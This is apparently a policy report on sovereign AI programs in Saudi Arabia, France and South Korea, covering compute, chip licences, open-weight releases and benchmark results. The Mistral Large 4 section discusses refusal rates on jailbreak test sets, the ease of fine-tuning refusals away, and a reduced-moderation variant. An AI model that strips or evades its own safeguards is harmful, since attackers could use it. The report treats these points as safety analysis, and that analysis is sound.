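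Chinese commentators were pleased with the deal. *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, who presents it as an example of Chinese weights becoming the foundation for other countries' indigenous models. "Indigenous" overstates Humain's role, since it commissioned the model and provided the platform, while a Chinese company supplied the base model and did the Arabic training.

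Releasing humain-m3 would probably add little danger, because MiniMax-M3 has been available for download since June. Humain's plan to wait for safety training is still sensible, particularly because developers often test harmful requests less thoroughly in Arabic than in English.

*HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* (Alhamawi, 2026) reports a second announcement, made in November, that the world's largest open-weight model, with 3 trillion parameters, would be available in Saudi Arabia in December. Humain is much more likely to host such a model than to have trained it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly fits the description, and no Saudi institution is known to have trained anything close to that size. Humain also promised to own its entire "stack", the layers of technology from chips to applications. Owning servers that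 run a Chinese model gives Humain control over access and data, but doesn't show that Humain could build the next such model itself.

### Chips and data centres

Humain's hardware plans are much larger than its record with models. Nvidia has announced a first delivery of 18,000 GB300 chips. Saudi Gazette reports that the two companies also plan data centres with several hundred thousand Nvidia chips and up to 500 megawatts of power. Qualcomm is to supply chips for another 200 megawatts, and AMD and Cisco are working with Humain on further infrastructure. Amazon has committed more than $5 billion to an "AI Zone" with Humain. Google Cloud and the Public Investment Fund have announced a $10 billion hub.

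Almost all of these figures are targets. Some capacity is certainly running, because Humain Chat and Humain Node are live and Groq, an American chip company, serves OpenAI's open-weight models from Humain's data centres. But none of these services needs anywhere near 500 megawatts, and Humain does not appear to have published how many megawatts it has running.

American export licences limit how quickly Humain can carry out its plans. At two kilowatts per chip, the 35,000 GB300s that the US government authorised in 2025 would draw about 70 megawatts. A 500-megawatt build-out would take about 250,000 chips, seven times as many. Unlike the UAE, Saudi Arabia still needs a licence for such purchases. Humain can turn to other suppliers if Nvidia has a shortage, but they are also American, so the US government could restrict those sales too.

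The security and reporting conditions on the 2025 authorisation are aimed mainly at China, which makes the MiniMax deal delicate. Letting MiniMax train on a Saudi server would give a Chinese company access to the chips, which merely running Chinese weights there does not. Humain did not say in its September announcement where the training took place. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) treats the deal as part of a wider Saudi effort to deepen ties with China while pursuing American technology partnerships.

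Much of the planned capacity is also for other developers' models. Humain is to set aside at least 50 megawatts for the Canadian developer Cohere, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*. That would power about 25,000 GB300s, more than Nvidia's first delivery. The French company Mistral has agreed to explore using Humain's data centres as part of a collaboration worth hundreds of millions of euros. The two companies plan to develop advanced models together, starting with cybersecurity and voice, and to build frontier models that perform well in Arabic.

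Groq's chips and the Qualcomm chips that Humain has ordered are for inference, which means running a finished model. They can serve millions of chatbot users but are of little use for training a large model. An inspector enforcing a cap on training compute would therefore care much more about Humain's Nvidia and AMD chips than about its total megawatts.

### A landlord that could become a laboratory

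Humain currently looks more like a host for other companies' models than a laboratory. The OECD describes a Saudi strategy centred on energy, data centres, semiconductors and connectivity, and aimed at selling computing power across Africa and Asia. Middle East AI News (2026) describes Humain Node as a marketplace where customers can switch between developers' models without rebuilding their systems. A company with that business has less reason than a university such as MBZUAI to spend heavily on its own model, or to give one away.

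That could change quickly, because money and chips are the problems Saudi Arabia is best placed to solve. If Humain used the first 18,000 chips from Nvidia only for training, at a third of their top speed, they would perform roughly 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in three months. That is about 45 times the compute used to train K2 Horizon's flagship and 500 times what SDAIA used for its from-scratch model. It would be harder to find a team that can keep a run of that size from failing. IFM needed forty rollbacks to finish a much smaller one, and SDAIA has published nothing comparable.

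For now, a ban on releasing powerful weights would affect Saudi Arabia very little. At most, Humain would have to keep humain-m3 private, and it could still sell access to the model. A cap on training compute would limit the country's future options rather than its current work. The US government could help enforce either limit through chip licences.

The release of humain-m3's weights would be only weak evidence of a change, since MiniMax made the model. Releasing the weights of ALLaM 34B or a larger successor would be stronger evidence, because it would show that Humain was willing to give away a product it now offers only through its own services. The clearest sign would be a technical report on a large from-scratch training run in a Saudi data centre, including the number of chips, the token count and the problems encountered. An earlier sign would be a decision to reserve tens of thousands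 of Nvidia chips for Humain's own researchers instead of tenants such as Cohere.

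## France: Mistral and the state behind it

Mistral AI, the Paris company with which Humain plans to develop models, has raised most of its money from private investors and has no government owner. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded it in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. It still belongs among the sovereign programs because the French state has invested in it, buys from it, promotes it abroad and has lobbied in Brussels for rules that suited it.

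It also matters more than most of them for the release of weights. In October 2026 Mistral published Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) calls it the strongest open-weight model from outside China.

### What the state gives and what it can forbid

Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, has held shares in Mistral since 2023 and has invested more money since then. The state is also a customer. In January 2026 the Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement that gives the forces and several attached research bodies access to Mistral's models on French infrastructure. The national employment agency also uses the models.

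President Macron has promoted Mistral with unusual energy. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, he told television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT. That June, he appeared with Mensch and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to promote Mistral's new computing business.

The French state helped Mistral most during the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was by then a Mistral adviser and shareholder. The three governments only partly succeeded. The final law imposes binding duties but lightens them for models released under a free and open-source licence, unless a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute.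 In July 2025 Mensch joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause in applying the law.

None of this gives the government control of the company. Bpifrance is a minority shareholder among many. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for printing advanced chips, bought about 11% in September 2025 for €1.3 billion. Other shareholders include the American venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed, and Nvidia. In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion in a round led by South Korea's Samsung, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). Landauro and Howcroft (2026), in *Mistral valorisé à environ €21 mds après une levée de fonds*, put the company's value at about €21 billion, so the new money bought roughly a seventh of it. The company now has American, Asian and Gulf money in it, and Boero (2026),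 in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?*, asks how far the "French champion" still controls its own capital.

French law matters more to a restraint agreement than the nationality of Mistral's shareholders. France screens foreign investment in AI and could probably block a takeover of Mistral, but no French law appears to let a minister stop the company from publishing a model. The AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that poses systemic risk, but withdrawal achieves little once people have copies. Abu Dhabi's government could stop a release with an informal order, whereas the French government would need a new law or the Commission's help. It could also press Mistral as a customer and investor, but this would work only as long as Mistral valued the state's business more than the release.

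### What Mistral gave away and what it kept to sell

Mistral's record only partly supports its reputation for openness. The table covers the company's main language models and draws on its own lists, *Model weights* and *Models Overview*.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | 7 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | Apache 2.0 |
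| December 2023 | Mistral Medium | Undisclosed | Closed |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Undisclosed | Closed |
| April 2024 | Mixtral 8x22B | 141 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| May 2024 | Codestral | 22 billion | Non-production use only |
| July 2024 | Mistral Nemo | 12 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | Research only |
| October 2024 | Ministral 8B | 8 billion | Research only |
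| October 2024 | Ministral 3B | 3 billion | Closed |
| January 2025 | Mistral Small 3 | 24 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | Undisclosed | Closed |
| June 2025 | Magistral Small | 24 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| June 2025 | Magistral Medium | Undisclosed | Closed |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| March 2026 | Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | Apache 2.0 |
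| April 2026 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128 billion | Modified MIT |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | About 1 trillion | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License |

For its first few months Mistral gave away all its models, which made an unknown company famous among programmers. It began to hold models back once it had something to sell. Its first two flagships, Medium and Large, were available only through its own service and its partners' clouds. Large 2 came with weights, but Willison noted at the time in *Mistral Large 2* that the licence covered only research and non-commercial use, and that businesses had to use the paid service. In 2025 Mistral often released models in pairs. It published the weights of Magistral Small, a reasoning model, but not those of the stronger Magistral Medium, and it did the same with its Devstral coding models that July.

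Fear of misuse does not explain this pattern. Mistral kept Ministral 3B closed, though it was among the smallest and least dangerous models the company had made, while anyone could download the much more capable Mixtral 8x22B. A three-billion-parameter model fits on a phone, and manufacturers will pay for one that works well. Mistral also stopped offering downloads of Codestral after the first version. Codestral completes programmers' code, another service that companies readily buy. If Mistral had chosen its releases by their danger, it would probably have tuned them for safety, but the company says on its page about its weights that it did not, so that users could set up their own moderation.

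Large 3 is the exception, since Mistral released what was then its biggest model under Apache 2.0. The most likely reason is competition, since by December 2025 Chinese companies were giving away models at least as good, and few businesses will pay for a licence when they can get an equivalent free. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* lists public weights but no information about the pre-training or fine-tuning data, so the model is open-weight but well short of fully open.

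Since then Mistral has looked for ways to let most people use its models freely while charging the customers with the most money. Medium 3.5 was free for commercial use except by companies with large revenue. The Decoder described this as a break with the Apache licence of Large 3 and Small 4, although Devstral 2, a coding model, had come with similar terms in December. Mistral has a lot of revenue to protect. Early in 2026, Mensch said he expected sales of more than €1 billion that year.

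### Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 through its own API on 6 October 2026. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the company planned to publish the weights on 27 October. It published them two days late. Mistral continued reinforcement learning during the preview, so the downloadable version is stronger than the one it previewed.

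The model, nicknamed "Le Chonk" after internet slang for a fat cat, is a mixture of experts with about 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. For each token it uses four of 128 experts, plus one shared expert. It reads text and images, handles up to a million tokens at once, and covers every official language of the European Union. The standard version needs eight Nvidia B300 chips. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a compressed version runs on four.

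Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Franzen says training took about two months. Mistral had not yet published its technical report when it released the weights, so outsiders can only estimate how much compute it used. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed, the total would be roughly 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times what IFM used for K2 Horizon's flagship. At a fifth of top speed, it would be 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

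According to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), the licence lets anyone use, change, retrain and redistribute the model, commercially or not, with one exception. A company needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use if it or an affiliate sells "model as a service", meaning hosted access in which customers largely control the inputs, settings or training data. A bank can run Large 4 internally, and a software company can build it into a product, but a cloud provider cannot offer it to customers without the separate licence. The boundary is vague for products in which users can type whatever they like.

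The exception protects Mistral's main source of income, which is hosting its models and adapting them for clients. It would also affect some sovereign programs. Humain Node, the Saudi marketplace for hosted models, is the kind of business that would need Mistral's permission. The licence is ineffective as a safety measure because the risk of breaching a contract will not deter someone planning a cyberattack.

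#### How good it is

Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, and the results partly support this. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the command-line test that IFM used, rose from 28% in the preview to 41%, just ahead of the 40% scored by GLM-5.3, from China's Z.ai. On Cognition's private FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's changes, it scored 19.7%, compared with 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These leads are too small to mean much. Its lead was larger in blind comparisons by human graders, where it won 64% of the time against both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

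Large 4 lost its lead on Terminal-Bench almost at once. Cornelißen reports that Moonshot AI was about to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 67%. Large 4 scored 26 on the Intelligence Index, a combination of tests run by the independent company Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese open-weight models in the comparison scored 32, and the leading closed models scored more than twice Large 4's score.

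#### What Mistral reported about cyberattacks

Mistral made its strongest claims about cybersecurity. In the preview, Large 4 scored 82% on a test in which a model must trigger a known flaw in open-source code and then repair it. Mistral said this was the highest score of any model. But Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused, so Maier is right that the ranking partly measures willingness to do the task. On the full Cyber Index, also from Artificial Analysis, the released version scored 51%. In Mistral's own chart, two Chinese open-weight models scored higher, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%.

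Mistral's main published safety result is a refusal rate. Large 4 refused 96.6% of the malicious cyber requests in three public test sets (JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm), compared with 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is a good result for the model as Mistral serves it. But Maier points out that it does not measure how the model behaves after someone fine-tunes the refusals away, which matters more for a downloadable model.

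In the three weeks before releasing Large 4, Mistral let cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities test a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. Most developers of open-weight models skip this precaution. Mistral does not appear to have published the testers' findings, or any test of whether Large 4 helps with biological or chemical weapons.

Mistral's handling of the preview is harder to defend. While Large 4 ran only on its own and its partners' servers, the company could see how people used the model, and it noticed some cyber misuse. It then published the weights and promised to tighten the safeguards over the following months. As Cornelißen observes, people who run the model themselves get such improvements only if they install a new version. Anyone misusing the model has every reason to keep the old one. The preview revealed a problem,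 as a monitoring period should, but the finding delayed the release by at most two days, if at all.

Mistral has a better case on marginal risk. An attacker could already download DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scores higher than Large 4 on the Cyber Index, or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refuses far less. Large 4 therefore probably added little to what attackers could do in October 2026. That defence would fail if Chinese companies stopped publishing their strongest models.

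### The argument from control

Mistral gives two main reasons for publishing weights. The first is that open source is essential to keep the best AI from ending up with a few companies, as Mensch told Dotson (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*.

The second concerns network defence. A security team often has to prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it, and closed models may refuse to help because the request looks like an attack. The team may also lose access altogether. Mistral argues that losing a capability in the middle of an incident can itself be a critical security risk. Lample made a similar point in Ortiz (2026), *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*, saying that companies can build defences on an open-weight model without fearing that someone will withdraw it. European customers already understood this risk after June 2026, when Washington's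 order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5, a model meant for defenders.

This is a good argument for letting defenders hold their own copies, but it doesn't show that everyone else needs one. Mistral could license the weights privately to hospitals, banks and ministries under contracts that forbid sharing them, and each would be just as safe from a cutoff. Mistral already gives the version with reduced moderation only to vetted partners.

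Under private licensing, vetting is slow, small organisations would miss out, and a file held by hundreds of customers may well leak. Mistral would also lose the free testing and publicity of a public release, which have been important to it since 2023. These are reasons for a company to dislike a ban on releasing powerful weights, but much weaker reasons for the French state to refuse one, since the state could keep what it wants most, a strong model that no foreign government can switch off.

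### Chips, data centres and debt

Mistral rented most of its computing power until 2025. That June it announced Mistral Compute, a business that would own chips, use some to train Mistral's models and rent the rest to customers. Nvidia said the first phase would use 18,000 Grace Blackwell chips. The first large site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million from a group of banks, including Bpifrance, to equip the site with 13,800 GB300 chips and 44 megawatts of power.

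Mistral also plans to spend €1.2 billion on data centres in Sweden, the first of which is due to open in 2027, and wants 200 megawatts of capacity across Europe by the end of that year. At the ratio of chips to power in Bruyères-le-Châtel, 200 megawatts would support about 63,000 GB300s. A campus planned at Fouju, east of Paris, would be much larger, with a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. Mistral's partners there are Bpifrance, Nvidia and the Emirati fund MGX, so the French and Emirati state-backed programs will share a site if the campus goes ahead.

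The September 2026 funding round will pay for part of this. Mistral described it as the largest equity round ever by a European technology company, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral AI lève trois milliards d’euros pour étendre sa « couche d’IA souveraine »* (2026). Mensch told Dotson that Mistral had raised roughly $6 billion in three years, while other laboratories had raised hundreds of billions to develop equivalent capabilities. The funding gap is real, but "equivalent" overstates Large 4's capabilities.

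The chips Mistral has already financed would allow a much bigger model. Running all 13,800 at a third of their top speed for three months would give about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the estimate for Large 4. Lample told Franzen that larger models would follow. Unlike Humain, Mistral has the engineers to use such a cluster. About 300 people work on its science team, and they have completed large training runs on two generations of Nvidia hardware. But Mistral depends on Nvidia as completely as the Gulf companies do. It says it operates its European service independently of other digital providers and under European law, which protects customers' data from American orders but would not help it get chips if Washington stopped a shipment.

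### Other governments' models

Mistral's early releases also made it a supplier to other sovereign programs. As of January 2026, six of the state-backed model projects in the CNAS index, including Danish Foundation Models, Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM, had built wholly or partly on its weights. Mistral's models accounted for 7 of the 36 cases in which a project disclosed a base model, second to Llama's 14, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*.

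PLLuM, announced in February, was the last new project of 2025 to use a Mistral base, even though European politicians talked about AI sovereignty all year. Chavez notes that European governments were turning to models trained from scratch, while Alibaba's Qwen gained about one new state project each quarter.

Mistral's licences probably contributed. PLLuM's developers used Mistral Nemo and Mixtral 8x7B, both under Apache 2.0. But a ministry looking for a stronger model in mid-2025 would have found Mistral's best ones closed or limited to research, while Alibaba offered many capable models with few conditions. Mistral's restrictions protected its revenue but somewhat reduced its influence over what other countries built.

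Large 3 removed that obstacle in December 2025, but Large 4 has partly restored it. Governments that adapt an existing model generally release the result under the base model's licence. A national model built on Large 4 would probably inherit the hosting rule, so local cloud companies would need Mistral's permission to sell access to it. Some governments may prefer to deal with Mistral directly. Morocco has partnered with the company to develop models in Arabic, Darija (the Moroccan dialect) and Amazigh, which gives it access to Mistral's engineers as well as its weights.

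## South Korea: a state tournament for national models

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT is choosing its national developers through a contest, whereas the French state backed a company that private investors had already chosen. The ministry gives several teams chips and data, compares their models about every six months, and drops the weakest. It launched the contest, called the Independent AI Foundation Model project, in June 2025. It wanted a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the best foreign models of the previous six months.

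In July 2026 alone, the teams published four large models. The ministry then dropped the developer of the highest-scoring one. By then, ministry officials had begun to doubt that the contest could keep up with American and Chinese companies.

### Fifteen bids for five places

*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that fifteen consortia applied and ten passed a document review. On 4 August 2025, after hearing the finalists' presentations, the ministry chose five: LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom and Upstage. LG, Naver and SK Telecom are among the country's best-known companies, while Upstage is a start-up. The five unsuccessful finalists included the internet company Kakao, the university KAIST, and Motif Technologies, a tiny start-up that got a second chance six months later.

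Most of the support came in kind. LG, NC AI and Upstage were each to get either 512 Nvidia B200 chips or 1,024 of the older H100s. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud got no chips in the first year, because the ministry was renting the other teams' chips from them. The ministry also set aside 44 billion won (about $33 million) for data: 10 billion for data that all the teams would share, 20 billion for broadcast video, and 2.8 billion for each of the five teams' own datasets. Upstage was the only team to ask for help with recruiting researchers from abroad.

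Kan and colleagues put the government's whole budget for the project at about $350 million, which might pay for one leading American model.

The ministry planned to cut the field from five teams to four, then three, then two, and to support the last two until the end of 2027. With a contest, officials don't have to guess in advance which company is best. But it also spreads scarce chips across teams that are solving the same problems separately, which later became the main complaint against it.

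### Do the teams have to publish their weights?

A promise of open release helped a team's bid from the start. When the ministry announced the five teams, it praised them for proposing open-source policies that would let other companies use their models commercially, according to Asia Business Daily. The four selection criteria covered a team's technical ability, goals, strategy and expected impact. Openness was not a separate criterion, so such a promise would have counted mainly towards expected impact.

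Kan and colleagues go further and describe the release of all technical components as a requirement of the competition. This cannot be literally true, because SK Telecom withholds part of its training data and still came first in the second evaluation. A requirement to publish only the weights would fit the teams' behaviour, since all four published theirs in July 2026. But the ministry does not appear to have announced any penalty for keeping weights private. Most likely, each team has to deliver whatever it proposed in its bid. In practice, it would then have to release its model, but it would have chosen how much to release and under what licence.

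If this is right, the Korean government could discourage releases without passing a law. It could stop rewarding open-source plans in the next round of scoring, or renegotiate with the three remaining teams. SK Telecom, which has its own chips, could still give up the subsidy and publish its model.

### Why Naver lost its place

The first evaluation, in January 2026, gave up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for the judgement of ten outside experts, and 25 for trials by 49 professional AI users. LG AI Research won easily, with a total of 90.2 and the highest or joint-highest score in every part. The ministry eliminated NC AI, which had the lowest total, as planned. It also eliminated Naver Cloud, which finished in the top four but failed a test of independence.

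According to Digital Today, the project notice defined an independent model as one that a Korean developer builds itself, from design through pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from raw text), rather than a fine-tuned foreign model. Teams could use open-source designs but had to train the weights from scratch. The ministry also wanted Korea to be able to develop and run the model in any circumstances, without licence restrictions or foreign interference. It expected teams to respect licences and disclose what they had borrowed.

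Naver had used vision and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen models, with the weights that Alibaba had trained. An encoder is a separate neural network that turns a picture or a recording into numbers that the language model can process. Naver said it had already developed its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. It also had a fair complaint about the timing, because the teams had already submitted their models when the ministry ruled that even auxiliary parts needed newly trained weights.

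The encoders did not expose Korea to a cutoff, since Alibaba cannot disable a file that Naver has downloaded. The ministry's argument about skills was better. A company that always borrows its encoders may never learn to make them, and would have to wait for Alibaba whenever it wanted a better one. The Emirati K2 Think and the Saudi humain-m3 would have failed outright by this standard, because their developers adapted entire Chinese models.

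The test for whether a model is "independent" mainly concerns its weights, so a team can pass while relying heavily on foreign data. SK Telecom's largest single source of English text, for example, is a collection that Nvidia published.

Removing two teams left the contest one team short, so the ministry opened an extra call. It allowed Naver Cloud and NC AI to enter, and in February it chose Motif.

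### How the best benchmark score came last

Kan and colleagues report that Motif, an unlikely contender, had fewer than thirty employees, had raised $17 million, and had the use of 768 B200 chips. They estimate that the computing for its new model, Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million at current prices. They called Motif 3 the best open-weight model from outside China, two months before Mistral released Large 4.

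The second evaluation kept the same division of 40, 35 and 25 points but changed what went into each part. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index supplied 25 of the 40 benchmark points. The other 15 came from tests of safety, reliability and performance in Korean run by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body. Professional users awarded 15 of the 25 user points, and the public awarded the other 10.

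On 18 August 2026 the ministry announced that Motif had been eliminated. It published the full scores nine days later, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. The scores appear in 최, 안 and 서 (2026), *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*.

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 | 35 |
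| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 | 37 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 | 31 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 | 47 |

The index scores in the last column use the August 2026 scale. Artificial Analysis has evidently changed the scale since then, because the best Chinese open-weight models scored only 32 in the October comparison with Mistral Large 4.

Motif first accepted the result and then objected, although it said it did not want to rejoin the contest. According to Lee (2026), *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, Motif asked why its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points in the ministry's scoring. The index runs to 100 but was worth 25 points, so the ministry in effect divided each score by four. Since no model comes close to 100, the teams could differ only within a small part of the range. The user trials were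 also worth 25 points, and the gap there between the best and worst teams was five points.

The user trials decided the result. Without the user points, Upstage would have had 51.8, Motif 51.7, SK Telecom 51.5 and LG 50.1, so Motif would have finished second and LG would have been eliminated. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister for science, said on the day of the announcement that the trials had not decided the result, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026), but this is hard to reconcile with the published scores.

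This makes it important whether the users knew whose model they were trying, which was Motif's other question. Kan and colleagues report that none of the testing was blind. Korean testers know LG from its kitchen appliances and SK Telecom from its phone service, but few would have heard of Motif. Some may have rated the well-known companies' models more generously, though the scores don't show how much difference this made.

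The ministry defended itself by saying that the project is supposed to produce models people will use. It had told the teams about the criteria in advance, and none had objected. It had also raised the share of the expert score for usability from 10 points to 15. A model can do well on benchmarks and still be annoying to work with, so user trials belong in such an evaluation. But hiding the models' names would have taken very little effort and made the result much easier to defend.

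Kan and colleagues heard that some of the experts had a different worry, that foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad. This is an odd reason to mark down a company that had just put its model on a public website, where anyone could download it. The fear makes sense only if it was about Motif's engineers and their unpublished know-how.

ZDNet Korea reported in August that rival teams thought Motif should first answer doubts about its own model. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency, which runs the project with the ministry, dismissed the objection on 10 September.

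In August the Korean state preferred models backed by large companies, existing services and domestic customers to the one with the strongest general capabilities. A ceiling on capability would threaten such a program less than one aimed only at catching up with the frontier.

### A.X K2, the winner of the second round

SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in A.X K1, the company's first-round entry. SK Telecom raised the number of experts in most layers from 192 to 256 but kept the active parameters at 33 billion, so the larger model needs little more computation for each word.

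Several other changes make the model cheaper to train and run. A.X K2 can take in about 262,000 tokens at once, and comparing every new token with all the earlier ones would be slow. A small scoring component first picks the 2,048 earlier tokens that seem most relevant, and the model concentrates on those. SK Telecom also did most of the training arithmetic with eight-bit numbers and released the weights in the same format, which halves the memory the weights need. The model runs on four Nvidia B300 chips, which a medium-sized company could afford.

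SK Telecom trained the model on 8.2 trillion tokens, selected from a pool of about 16.2 trillion. The first stage used 6.4 trillion tokens of general text, the second used 1.4 trillion chosen for difficult reasoning, and the third used 0.36 trillion of long documents. Although this is a national Korean model, most of the text was English. English made up 72.7% of the first stage and Korean 15.4%, and the English share rose in the later stages. Even the best Korean-language models apparently still have to learn most of what they know about science and programming from English text.

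#### What it can do

The model is strongest in mathematics and Korean. SK Telecom's *A.X-K2* reports a score of 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The model earned full marks on the first five problems and none on the sixth. The company let it revise its proofs repeatedly, so the score does not measure how well it does in one attempt. The problems had also been public for a year. The model's correct proofs for all eight problems in the second round of the 2026 Korean olympiad are better evidence, because those problems were newer.

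A.X K2 scored 45.8% on Apex, a set of very hard mathematics questions. DeepSeek-V4 Flash came second among the models SK Telecom compared, with 28.1%, and A.X K1 scored 1%. A.X K2 also had the best scores on two of three tests of Korean knowledge and language.

It did worse on other benchmarks. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, it scored 41%, against 53.5% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, here in at most ten searches, it scored 9.3%, against 29.1% for Z.ai's GLM-5.1. SK Telecom attributes this to limited reinforcement learning on agent tasks. Chinese companies had also already replaced the models used in these comparisons, or were about to. Kimi K3, for example, was public before the second evaluation ended.

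#### What SK Telecom published and what it kept

SK Telecom released A.X K2 under Apache 2.0, published a technical report and named the main public datasets. It did not release the Korean web text it had collected itself, about 1.37 trillion tokens. Some of the remaining data came from suppliers whose contracts allow SK Telecom to train on it and release the model, but not to share the data. A.X K2 is therefore open-weight but not fully open. To publish all the data, SK Telecom would have needed different contracts, and Korean publishers and broadcasters would probably have charged more for them or refused.

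A.X K2 is harder to recreate than K2 Horizon because another laboratory would have to collect its own Korean text. This would matter only if SK Telecom stopped publishing the weights.

Safety training rewards the model for giving a safe answer where possible, so that it does not refuse every suspicious request. According to the model card, hostile prompts may still produce harmful content, and users should not use the model for disinformation or try to get around its safeguards. The card includes no refusal rates or results on cyberattacks or weapons.

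The state tested the models for safety, and in the first evaluation the AI Safety Institute, a government body, worked with NIA on this part of the benchmarks. But safety was only part of a score worth 10 points in January and 15 in August, and the ministry has not described a result that would have disqualified a team. The teams had also posted their weights by July, weeks before the August verdict. Testing before publication would have required only a short delay, since the ministry was evaluating the same models anyway.

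Hugging Face counted 6,757 downloads of A.X K2 in one month. Most Korean users will access the model through SK Telecom's own services.

### The LG, Upstage and Motif models

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 billion | 33 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 750 billion | Unconfirmed | Public weights, licence unconfirmed |
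| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | Under about 344 billion | Unconfirmed | Public weights, licence unconfirmed |
| Motif 3 | Motif | 314 billion | 13.2 billion | Public weights, licence unconfirmed |

The figure for Solar Open 2 follows from Kan and colleagues' statement that the two start-ups' models are less than half the size of the other two. In 2025 the ministry praised open-source policies that permit commercial use, so the teams it selected then presumably allow at least some commercial use. The licences could still carry conditions like those Mistral attaches to Large 4, so a business should check the licence file before building on any of these three models.

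K-EXAONE 2.0 is more than three times the size of LG's first-round model. LG built it by "upcycling", which *'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'…모델별 전략 뜯어보니* (정, 2026) describes as reusing the weights of its existing model to make a larger one quickly. This saves computing power because the larger model doesn't have to be trained from scratch. Naver had also reused trained weights, but LG's came from its own model.

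LG had dominated the first round, but its enlarged model had the lowest index score in the second. Lim Woo-hyung, who jointly heads LG AI Research, argued that a company cannot close the gap with the largest foreign developers using only small models, and called the slower progress a necessary stage of technical testing. Motif did much better with less than half the parameters, which counts against his argument. But the two companies had different goals, since Motif needed a good score in August and LG was preparing for a still larger model.

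Upstage did well with the expert judges because it had begun connecting Solar Open 2 to Daum, a large Korean web portal, and was working with FuriosaAI, a Korean company that designs AI chips. Korean chips could eventually reduce the program's dependence on Nvidia. So far they are mainly an option for running models, and all the training chips the ministry has promised are American.

### More chips, and a later date for the winners

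The ministry provided about 768 B200s in the first half of 2026 and promised about 1,000 for the second. According to Kim (2026), in *Top AAII Motif Eliminated*, each of the three teams would get 1,000, along with 40 billion won (about $30 million). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, later told the National Assembly that the project supplies about 1,000 chips per company, though some reports imply that the teams would share the 1,000. A thousand B200s running at a third of their top speed could repeat A.X K2's pre-training in under a month.

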